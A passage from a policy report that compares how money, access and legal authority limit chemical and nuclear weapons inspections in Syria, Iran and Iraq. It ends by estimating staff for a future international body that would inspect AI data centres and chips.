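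Industry inspections therefore mainly improve the accuracy of declarations, which is useful because inspectors choose plants from them. If the same error rate applied to all 4,441 OCPFs on the list, about 97 would be there by mistake. The inspections do not show how many plants are missing from the list.

Finding no violations at 137 plants is also weak evidence about the other 4,304. A state that wanted a chemical weapon would need only one plant. If 95 OCPFs had been in violation, inspectors would have had about a 5% chance of finding none of them, even if they had picked plants completely at random and always recognised a violation.

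Inspectors rarely test what a plant is making. They took and analysed samples on 11 industry inspections in 2015, six in 2019, none in 2021 or 2022, and six out of 200 in 2024. The decline began before the pandemic, while the total number of inspections was still 241 a year.

Checks at headquarters turn up many more inconsistencies. When countries trade chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3, both must declare the amount if it exceeds a threshold. In 2023, 567 of 807 such transfers (70%) showed discrepancies. Many probably come from differences in how customs offices and companies keep records, and the OPCW runs workshops to help countries resolve them. With so many discrepancies, an illegal shipment could easily be mistaken for another accounting error. Reducing them may improve detection more than a few extra inspections would, because the comparison covers every declared transfer above the threshold.

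### Inspectors after the end of the stockpiles

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile of chemical weapons. By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of about 70,500 tonnes of the most dangerous declared chemical weapons from eight countries. It stopped inspecting storage sites that year. In 2024 its inspectors spent 163 inspector-days at destruction plants, mostly checking the disposal of leftover parts and waste.

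The end of this work sharply reduced what countries pay the OPCW for checking their weapons and former weapons plants. The OPCW budgeted for €2.0 million in these payments in 2022, but expects about €250,000 in 2026 and €190,000 in 2027.

Although income fell, the budget for verification rose by almost 10%, from €30.3 million in 2022 to €33.2 million in 2026. That is probably a little less than the rise in prices. The total budget grew by 18%, partly because the 2026 total includes €2.2 million for security and the mission in Syria. Verification's share therefore fell from 43% to 40%.

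In 2024, the OPCW also put all its inspector posts into one group with two units. One works mainly on industry, and the other on weapons destruction, emergencies and training. A single group should make it easier to move people from planned inspections to urgent missions, but each move takes time away from industry visits.

The budget decisions do not include the number of inspectors, but the OPCW reports that 53 attended at least one training course between October 2025 and March 2026, so it had at least that many. Together they spent 984 days in training, an average of almost 19 days each in about five months. The hypothetical inspectorate described earlier allowed 15 days of training a year, which would be far too few for inspectors who have to work with explosives and toxic chemicals.

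Training also has to replace experience that inspectors no longer get from regular work. In October 2024 OPCW staff and American colleagues practised verification tasks that the organisation had not carried out for more than ten years. Eleven new inspectors had started a 12-week course the month before. The OPCW had also rehired some former inspectors, and it asked them and departing inspectors to pass on what they knew.

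Japan is still destroying chemical weapons that it abandoned in China, and the number declared has grown as the two countries have found more. At the end of 2024, China had declared about 153,700 items, and Japan had destroyed 118,600 of them. By the end of January 2026, the number declared had reached 174,400, and Japan had destroyed 149,400. The OPCW spent 241 inspector-days on abandoned weapons in 2024, more than on all Schedule 1 plants.

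Missions outside the normal inspection programme, such as investigations in Syria and a visit to Ukraine, took even more time. They used 820 inspector-days in 2024, enough for about 98 visits to OCPFs. Even after the stockpiles had been destroyed, weapons-related inspections and missions together took 37% of all inspector-days that year, although they made up only 13% of the inspections.

### More than 100 places to check in Syria

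Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme, but the declaration was incomplete. Syria later amended it 20 times, with additions including a production plant, four research facilities and six chemical agents. By the end of 2024, OPCW staff had raised 26 issues about the declaration and resolved only seven.

OPCW inspectors could visit some sites while Bashar al-Assad was in power. They were supposed to inspect two branches of a Syrian research centre twice a year. In November 2018, during the third round of these inspections, they found a Schedule 2 chemical at one branch. Six years later, Syria had still not explained its presence, and inspectors had completed only eight more rounds instead of the required 12.

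Since Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities have opened many more places to inspectors. The OPCW has begun a full inventory of the old programme's sites, equipment and munitions (OPCW, 2026). The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that more than 100 sites may have been involved, in addition to the 26 Syria had declared.

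The OPCW and Syria have given different counts of the sites that inspectors have visited. In January 2026 the OPCW counted 19 since the previous March, including four that Syria had already declared, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). That same month, Syria's delegate told the UN Security Council that the figure was 23. The OPCW reported 20 in March 2026. In May, Syria's mission to the OPCW said that it had helped inspectors visit 32 suspected sites since Assad's fall, and that its reports on another 14 had helped to shorten the list considerably. The Syrian counts may include visits that the OPCW records separately.

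At the OPCW's rate of about 20 sites a year, inspecting the remaining 80 or more would take at least four years from March 2026, or closer to three at the rate implied by the Syrian figure. Both estimates assume one visit per site is enough, but inspectors have already returned to several sites.

If 80 sites still needed a first visit, half of them needed a second, and each visit took six people three days, the 120 visits would take 2,160 inspector-days. That is almost as many as all 200 industry inspections took in 2024. Spread over four years, it would be 540 inspector-days a year, enough for about 65 visits to other chemical production facilities (OCPFs).

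The visits in Syria have found far more than the industry inspections. By March 2026 the OPCW considered that Syria should perhaps have declared at least two of the 20 places. Samples from one site contained a chemical warfare agent, and samples from another showed signs of nerve agents. The two kinds of inspection are not directly comparable, because inspectors in Syria follow tips and documents about a weapons programme they know existed, while most industry visits go to plants that nobody suspects. Still, the results show how much good information about where to look helps inspectors.

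Evidence can disappear before inspectors reach a site. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, Syria. Inspectors could not visit safely until late January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. The Syrian authorities said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. Inspectors saw pieces there that might have come from them. More money might have paid for better protection, but it would not have made the area safe.

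In May 2026 inspectors confirmed a much larger find. Syria's mission said Syrian teams had discovered 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions of types used in earlier chemical attacks. According to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August, the first chemical munitions it had verified as destroyed in Syria since 2014. By October Syria had handed over more than 100,000 documents. If an analyst could assess 100 a day, reading them all once would take at least 1,000 working days, or a year's work for about five people. Translating them and comparing them with samples and interviews would take longer.

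The list is so long that the OPCW no longer treats all sites as equally urgent. On a visit to Damascus in October 2026, Dallafior said the priority was to assess the sites of most concern for proliferation. A nuclear inspectorate makes the same choice when it concentrates on plutonium, but in Syria this also leaves low-priority sites unguarded for longer.

Most of the money for this work comes from voluntary contributions. The OPCW's members decided that these should be the main source of funding for the Syria mission "insofar as sustainable", and agreed to review the question in 2026. They put only €438,498 of the organisation's own money, taken from the 2023 balance, into a special fund for 2026. Spread over the 540 inspector-days in the example, this comes to about €810 a day, little more than the IAEA's travel costs in 2018. After similar travel costs, almost nothing would be left for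 salaries, laboratories or security.

The United Kingdom alone has given £3.5 million to the OPCW's trust fund for Syria since Assad fell, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. That is about €4 million, roughly nine times the amount in the special fund.

In late November 2026, Syria asked for a joint plan and timetable to complete the inspections and destruction, as Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports. The OPCW would find it hard to commit to dates several years ahead, because donors can stop giving at any time and it had just decided to pause its deployments to Syria in December.

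## Telling a shortage of money from a lack of access or authority

In Syria, danger rather than a lack of money kept OPCW inspectors away from the military base near Aleppo until the cylinders had gone. Member states should find out whether a lack of money is keeping inspectors away before they pay for more inspectors.

### Three questions about an unchecked site

When inspectors didn't check a site they should have, an analyst can ask whether more inspectors could have got in, whether they had the legal right to look there, and whether they knew where to go. If all three answers are yes, the inspectorate probably lacked money or staff. If any answer is no, extra inspectors would have made no difference at that site.

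The OPCW's plan for 2026 leaves out 31 industry inspections because of a shortage of money. Countries had declared the plants, the convention allows the visits, and inspectors made 241 of them each year before the pandemic. By contrast, a larger budget would not raise the convention's cap on visits to Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs in any one country.

A shortage of money and a lack of access or authority can both limit inspections in the same country. Suppose a country has 20 sites, its government opens eight of them to inspectors, and the inspectorate can afford to visit six. More money would pay for visits to the other two open sites, but inspectors could not visit a ninth until the government opened it.

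Refused requests, idle trained inspectors and unspent money all suggest that access is the problem. When declared sites in a cooperative country wait years for a visit, that suggests a lack of money. But the number of refusals can mislead, because an inspectorate without enough staff may never request a visit it can't make. To tell the two problems apart, member states would need to know how many visits the inspectorate planned, requested and carried out, and how many requests governments refused.

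Money can sometimes help inspectors who don't know where to go, because it pays for satellite images and analysts. It can't buy a legal right or a government's consent in the same way.

### Iran since June 2025

According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one other location with nuclear material. By the end of June 2025 the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

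IAEA inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August. In September the agency and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for further inspections. The agency then gave notice of visits to four undamaged facilities in Tehran and of seven more inspections or design checks in Isfahan, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran at first let inspectors into only one of these facilities, a research reactor in Tehran. By mid-November inspectors had visited seven of the 13 facilities that the June attacks had not affected, but none of the damaged ones.

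This partial access did not last. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November 2025, the day the IAEA's Board passed a resolution asking for reports on its uranium. New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped inspections altogether. Since then inspectors have visited only Bushehr, in early June and in September. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that, when the Board met in November, these were still the only inspections in the latest quarter.

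Bushehr accounts for three of the 22 declared facilities, so coverage by facility is 14%. This figure makes the situation look better than it is, because the material that worries governments most is elsewhere. Bushehr's reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, AP reports.

Just before the June 2025 attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At 60%, this contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by late November 2026 they had not seen it for more than 17 months. The agency can't say how much of it remains or where it is.

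Checking this stock would normally be cheap. If it were in one accessible store, two inspectors could spend two days there each month. Allowing the same time again for travel or rest, the visits would take 96 calendar-days of inspectors' time a year. At the rates used earlier, that is about one inspector's annual field time and would cost about €220,000, or 0.1% of the verification budget. Bombed tunnels would make the first visits slower and more expensive, but the cost would still be small.

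The agency also had money set aside. In September 2025, with most sites closed, it put the cost of monitoring the 2015 nuclear deal and the additional protocol in Iran at €10.4 million a year. Donors had pledged enough to cover the part outside the regular budget until the end of January 2026, according to the IAEA's *September 2025 Board Report* (2025).

Inspectors were also available. In September 2026 France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States said the agency was "fully prepared" to resume work at short notice, in a statement which the UK government published as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) said there were no inspections that summer because Iran had not provided the access the agency had requested.

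The inspectors had a clear right to visit the declared facilities, because Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force. Their rights elsewhere were weaker even before the war. Iran stopped applying the additional protocol in February 2021, and inspectors have had no complementary access since. That month they also lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Even if Iran opened every declared facility, the agency still could not give credible assurance that nothing undeclared exists.

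Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks, and inspectors had to cancel their first visit. Okaz's *«الوكالة الذرية» : 440 كيلوغراماً من اليورانيوم الإيراني في المجهول* reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

Iran has given reasons for keeping inspectors out. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". JNS's *Iran* reports that on 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the IAEA could not demand access to bombed sites unless it first condemned the attacks. Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff* reports that Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information about its facilities to the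 United States and Israel.

The four Western governments accept that safety concerns have affected inspections, but they cite the IAEA's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason now prevents a return. Iran's fear of another attack is reasonable, since several nuclear sites have been hit twice. But that fear does not explain why Iran has also withheld the written reports on the damaged facilities that its safeguards agreement requires, since it can submit those without a visit from inspectors. Whichever side is right, the gap in inspections results from war and politics rather than the IAEA's budget.

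The agency could still buy some information without entering a site. Early in 2026 its analysts saw regular vehicle traffic in commercial satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. More images might have shown more vehicles, but they would not have shown what the vehicles were carrying.

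In September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, the first referral in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. If this pressure or a peace agreement reopens the sites, the agency will suddenly need many more inspector-days to find out what is left at the damaged plants, and a shortage of money could then become the main limit.

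### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq is a useful comparison because inspectors' access, powers and information all changed there over about 15 years.

| Period | Access in practice | Right to look | Information about where to go | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1991 | Declared nuclear material | Narrow | Mostly Iraq's own declarations | Missed a secret nuclear programme |
| 1991–1998 | Wide, but often obstructed | Any site | Defectors, documents and foreign intelligence | Uncovered and dismantled that programme |
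| 1998–2002 | Limited checks of declared nuclear material | Any site on paper | Mainly satellite images | Could not tell whether work had resumed |
| 2002–2003 | Prompt at almost every site | Any site, with stronger powers | Earlier records and tips from states | Found banned missiles but no revived nuclear programme |

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found it in place. In other buildings on the same site, Iraq was secretly developing ways to enrich uranium. The agency could in principle have asked for a special inspection, but it had no information to justify one. Doubling the number of routine visits would mostly have meant more counts of the same reactor fuel.

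After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and make a bomb before inspectors noticed. Monthly visits would have had a much better chance of catching this than two a year. More money could therefore have protected the declared fuel by paying for more visits, but finding the secret enrichment work required wider powers and better information.

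After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA the task of dismantling Iraq's nuclear programme and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Their inspectors had the authority to go anywhere. The Arms Control Association describes how Iraq deceived, obstructed and threatened them for eight years. UNSCOM still supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. By October 1997 the IAEA had a coherent picture of the nuclear programme and saw no sign that Iraq could still produce useful amounts of weapons material.

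Outside information was especially important in uncovering the biological programme. Iraq denied having made biological weapons until 1995, when UNSCOM confronted it with evidence that it had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals needed. A random visit to a laboratory would probably not have shown this.

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. For almost three years, until November 2002, UNMOVIC had an income and a growing list of trained inspectors but could not enter Iraq. By the end of February 2003 it had trained 380 people, according to its *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). While inspectors were shut out, the IAEA kept studying satellite images, but it later said this was no substitute for being there.

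### Sixteen weeks of inspections in 2002–2003

When Iraq let inspectors back in, they made 968 inspections in 16 weeks, nearly a third of the number of field activities the IAEA carried out worldwide in 2024. UNMOVIC made 731 of the inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA made 237 at 148, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003).

At the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had 202 staff in Iraq, including 84 inspectors, and 75 professional staff at headquarters in New York. It used eight helicopters and an aeroplane, and had a laboratory in Baghdad. The IAEA's teams averaged 14 people. If each of UNMOVIC's 277 staff cost €150,000 a year in today's money, as assumed earlier for an inspector, their pay for the 16 weeks would have come to about €13 million. The aircraft, the equipment and the IAEA's teams would add to that.

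UNMOVIC supervised the destruction of 72 al Samoud 2 missiles, which could fly farther than the Security Council's 150 km limit. It also found 231 illegally imported missile engines and 14 empty rocket warheads made for chemical weapons, but no mobile weapons laboratories. The inspections did not shorten the long list of open questions about weapons that Iraq said it had destroyed in 1991.

The IAEA found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, according to its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003). It had inspected more than 1,600 buildings, taken air and water samples, and traced Iraq's purchases abroad, but it warned that it had not had time to finish its assessment. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country. It concluded in 2004 that the nuclear programme had ended in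 1991 and that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, so the inspectors had been right not to report any.

Money made this pace possible by paying for helicopters, laboratories and enough people to visit nearly nine sites a day. But the inspectors could use these resources only because Iraq had let them in under threat of war. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* judged that the inspections seemed to benefit from the stronger authority of a new Security Council resolution. The IAEA made the vast majority of its visits unannounced, and Iraq admitted its inspectors to every place they asked to see, including presidential compounds and private homes.

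Stronger powers helped inspectors get into buildings more than they helped them interview people. UNMOVIC had the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private, but it held only 14 of the 54 interviews it requested. Hiring more interviewers would not have persuaded frightened scientists to talk. When the inspectors left, they had still not interviewed some of the scientists who had helped to destroy anthrax.

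About a dozen countries gave UNMOVIC useful information, much of which it used to plan inspections. The IAEA repeatedly asked for tips it could act on but received only limited information. Several states also gave the agency documents about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq, which it concluded were forgeries. An inspectorate therefore needs money for its own analysts even when governments share intelligence freely.

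Inspectors had visited about four fifths of the sites before 1998, so in 2002 they started with knowledge that had taken eight years to collect. A new inspectorate with the same staff and powers would probably have achieved less in 16 weeks.

In Iraq, the separate contributions of money, powers and intelligence cannot be measured cleanly, because all three increased after 1991. The period from 1999 to 2002 comes closest to isolating one factor, because UNMOVIC had money and broad rights but no access, and made no inspections. Once access returned, money had a large effect.

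### Treaties without a right to inspect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing, including those of China, India and the United States. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, therefore operates as a preparatory body, which can run sensors and train inspectors but can't send them to investigate a suspected test.

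The CTBTO's sensors recorded and located all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, so inspectors would have known where to go. But they had no right to go there, and North Korea is itself one of the states that must ratify the treaty before it enters into force. More money could improve the sensors or pay for larger exercises like the five-week practice inspection that the CTBTO held in Jordan in 2014, but it could not make a real inspection possible.

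Once the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is in force, a member could request an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, but at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve it. Staff and equipment would then matter a great deal, because inspectors would be looking for signs of one nuclear explosion in an area that could be larger than many cities.

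The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it created no inspectorate. Its members set up a support unit of three people in 2006 and in 2022 agreed to add a fourth. The unit helps run meetings and collects the yearly reports that states send about their laboratories and disease outbreaks. It has no authority to visit laboratories or check whether the reports are true.

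A state that suspects another of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The Soviet Union, one of those five, ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the convention. Defectors eventually revealed much of it.

If members raised the unit's staff from four to 40, it could compare the yearly reports with scientific papers and trade data, and press the many states that send no report. That would be useful, but the unit would still not inspect any laboratories. States spent years negotiating a protocol that would have allowed visits, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. If they ever agree on one, there are so many laboratories that money would soon limit inspections too.

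### Do states restrict budgets to avoid inspection?

A shortage of money can't always be separated cleanly from a lack of authority, because the same governments control both. A state that fears intrusive inspections can publicly support strong inspection powers and then vote for a budget too small to use them. The IAEA Board's rules make this possible by allowing 12 of its 35 members to block a budget.

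The best example comes from the CTBTO. In 2001 the US government, which opposed the treaty, stopped paying for preparations for on-site inspections, the intrusive part of the work, but continued to fund the sensor network, which gave it useful data.

Iran makes a related accusation. In June 2026 its mission in Vienna said the United States had used threats to the IAEA's budget to prevent Israel's full suspension from the agency after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, according to Savage Minds. Iran cited declassified American documents. Iran is not a neutral source, but the United States did suspend its participation in the agency for several months in 1982–1983 after a vote against Israel's credentials. Even if the accusation is accurate, it shows a government using money to protect an ally's membership, not to weaken inspections.

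Iran has complained that safeguards take too much of the IAEA's budget. This fits the theory better, because Iran has the most to fear from safeguards, but there is no sign that its complaint set the ceiling. Iran pays little of the budget and has one vote.

The states that did most to hold the budget down don't fit the theory well. The Geneva Group applied zero real growth across the UN system, including to organisations that inspect nobody. Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, which have pressed hardest for inspections in Iran. Three of the four are nuclear-weapon states, which open their facilities to the IAEA only by voluntary offer, so a smaller inspectorate does little to protect them. At the OPCW, India argued for more industry inspections even though its large chemical industry is subject to them.

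The desire to save money explains most of these budget decisions better than fear of inspection does. Governments that have wanted to avoid intrusive checks have usually had more direct means, such as refusing to ratify a treaty, rejecting a protocol or denying inspectors entry. A budget cut is more suspicious when it affects only one kind of inspection rather than the whole organisation, or when the government proposing it would itself be inspected.

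## Estimating the workload of an AI inspection body

No international body inspects AI development yet, so planners have to estimate such a body's workload from published proposals and counts of data centres and chips.

### What inspectors would check

Most proposals would control AI through the chips that run it. Companies train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from very few manufacturers. Analysts count these chips in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. A newer chip can count as several H100s, so inspectors would find fewer physical chips than a count in H100-equivalents suggests. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP.

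*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes some of the strictest rules. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. Governments would also restrict some AI research and interview the people able to do it, probably thousands or tens of thousands.

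Other proposals set much looser limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four ban training runs above a stated size, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections of suspected violations, and three include inspections of chip factories.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification for activities that use thousands of chips for several months:

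- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each complete layer should be able to verify compliance without the others, so a state would have to defeat all six to hide a violation.

In a simpler version, inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) prefers tracking chips from the factory to relying on finding secret data centres later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a chip registry with random audits. It also proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA that would begin by evaluating advanced AI models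 and only later try out inspections of data centres.

These proposals describe the inspectors' tasks in much more detail than the number of inspectors. The main text of the draft agreement doesn't estimate staff or cost. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that enforcement gets more expensive as the threshold falls, but they don't estimate by how much. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) does report a cost for one task, between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for a network of servers to check where chips are.

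### Counting data centres and chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks large AI data centres through satellite images, building permits and company announcements. In late November 2026 it listed 99 sites that together had enough power for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. The table shows the five largest and, for comparison, a large Chinese site described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

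| Site | Country | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | United States | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | United States | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | United States | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | United States | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | United States | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| Horinger (Huawei) | China | 170 MW | 81,000 |

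Most of the 99 sites are in the United States, including 15 in Texas. When Epoch's list had 86 sites, only three were Chinese, according to GLOBAÏA's *The Build-out* (2026). The low count probably reflects a lack of public information in China more than a lack of construction, so an inspection body would need the Chinese government to declare its sites.

The list is also incomplete elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, but the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says the list mainly includes sites that will use at least 100 MW when complete. A year earlier the list had only 13 sites. Much of the increase since then must come from a wider search, because a large data centre takes more than a few months to build.

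The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI computing capacity in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The total has been growing 3.3-fold each year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. If it kept growing at that rate, it reached about 45 million by December.

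The list of sites gives a somewhat lower figure. The five largest have about 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At the same ratio, all 99 sites would have about 17 million. If those sites make up 46% of the total, there are 37 million worldwide. A planner could reasonably start from 40 million.

### How quickly a site could break the rules

Nuclear inspectors work from a significant quantity and a timeliness goal. A limit on training runs can give AI inspectors both. An H100 can carry out about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 29,000 chip-days. The table shows how long it would take to reach three of the proposed limits.

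| H100s used | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

The shortest times are underestimates, because developers can't divide a small run efficiently among a million chips. Even so, the choice of limit greatly affects the inspectors' task. A site with 100,000 chips would need most of a year to reach 10^27 FLOP, so monthly inspections would have about nine chances to catch the run. The same site could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than a day.

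If inspectors arrived at random about once a month and stayed for three days, they would be on site for about 10% of the year and have only about a 10% chance of being there during a seven-hour run. They would also have to recognise the run. Two people walking through a data centre can see someone removing a rack of servers, but not which program the servers are running.

Small clusters are a problem for the draft agreement too. It allows 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and a cluster of that size could pass the 10^22 FLOP threshold for approval in 18 days. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about five years, unless the owner combined the cluster with other exempt ones.

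### Staffing inspections at 100 sites

A planner can work out the staff needed for three levels of inspection by assuming there are about as many sites as Epoch lists. If four inspectors spend three days at each site, each visit takes 12 inspector-days. They would compare the operator's inventory with the chips in the racks, check serial numbers on a random sample, photograph the equipment and look for tampering.

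Inspectors would have to test that a chip works and verify its identity using the cryptographic key stored inside it, because labels can be copied. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the indictment alleges a plan to show inspectors non-working replicas of servers with copied serial-number stickers.

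The sampling formula used for nuclear material shows whether 12 inspector-days would be enough. Suppose a site should have 100,000 chips, but the operator has replaced 1,000 with dummies and moved the real ones elsewhere, where they could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month. Inspectors would have to test 230 chips for a 90% chance of finding a dummy, which would take about two and a half inspector-days at five minutes per chip. If the operator had replaced only 100 chips, inspectors would have to test 2,277 for the same chance, which would take 24 inspector-days, twice the total for the whole visit.

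The next table gives the staff needed to inspect 100 sites if each inspector has 100 field days a year. The last column adds a day of travel or rest for every day on site, as in the earlier nuclear example.

| Inspection plan | Inspector-days on site | Inspectors, without travel | Inspectors, with travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visit a year | 1,200 | 12 | 24 |
| Monthly visits | 14,400 | 144 | 288 |
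| Two people present at all hours | 219,000 eight-hour shifts | 1,100 | 1,100 |

Keeping two people at a site around the clock takes 17,520 working hours a year. Someone who works 200 eight-hour days provides 1,600 hours, so each site needs 11 people. They would live nearby, so the estimate doesn't include travel.

Monthly visits would take slightly more inspectors than the IAEA's core group of about 275, and a permanent presence would take four times as many. Travel would be easier to reduce than in nuclear inspection, because many of the sites are close together. A team based in Texas could reach 15 of them in the state.

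If an agreement covered 20 chip factories and packaging plants as well as data centres, keeping two people at each of those 20 sites would take another 220 staff. Interviewing 10,000 researchers once a year, with two interviewers spending half a day on each, would take 10,000 working days, or 50 people working 200 days each. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes full-time auditors inside selected AI organisations, citing the resident inspectors of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent.

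The body would also have to review applications for training runs. Many universities and small companies could apply, because a run of 10^22 FLOP takes only about 290 chip-days. If the body received 5,000 applications a year and each took two days to review, it would need another 50 people.

### Lowering the threshold

The number of sites rises steeply as the threshold falls. The figures for the two lower thresholds in the next table come from 2023 estimates quoted by Koopmanschap and Barten. The staff numbers are based on the same assumption of four-person, three-day visits and exclude travel.

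| Smallest site covered | Approximate H100-equivalents | Sites | Inspectors for annual visits | Inspectors for monthly visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 100,000 | 99 on Epoch's list | 12 | 143 |
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 335–1,325 | 40–159 | 482–1,908 |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | 10,000–30,000 | 1,200–3,600 | 14,400–43,200 |

The 2023 estimates cover all data centres, many of which have few or no AI chips. An inspection body might rule out most of those using sales records and electricity bills. But the estimates probably miss company-owned and Chinese sites, and they don't include anything built since 2023.

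Smaller sites also need shorter visits. If two people spent one day a year at each site above 0.1 MW, the body would need between 200 and 600 inspectors, not counting travel time. It could reduce that number further by visiting only a random sample of sites, as the OPCW does with chemical plants, but this would lower the chance of detection at each site.

An inspection body may have to cover smaller sites over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. To keep covering the same abilities, the body would have to lower its threshold just as fast. A threshold that started at 100 MW would fall to 10 MW in about two years and 0.1 MW in a little over six. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research partly to slow this decline.

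The proposal would also make owners move their chips into monitored facilities, which none of the other seven would do. If the world's 40 million H100-equivalents were all in sites of 100,000 each, there would be 400 sites, and monthly visits would take 576 inspectors, not counting travel. Moving the chips would be expensive for the owners and would require every government to cooperate, but inspectors would not have to search thousands of small buildings.

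Some owners would try to hide their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find sites above 10 MW because these sites have large cooling equipment. They rely on one test, in which software found every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones. They think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection if a state concealed it. They estimate that about a million chips have no traceable owner.

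Electricity records can narrow the search, but cryptocurrency mines also draw large amounts of power day and night, and the US government has identified 137 of them. Investigating 50 suspicious sites a year, with ten people at each for five days, would take 2,500 inspector-days, or 25 more inspectors, not counting travel.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

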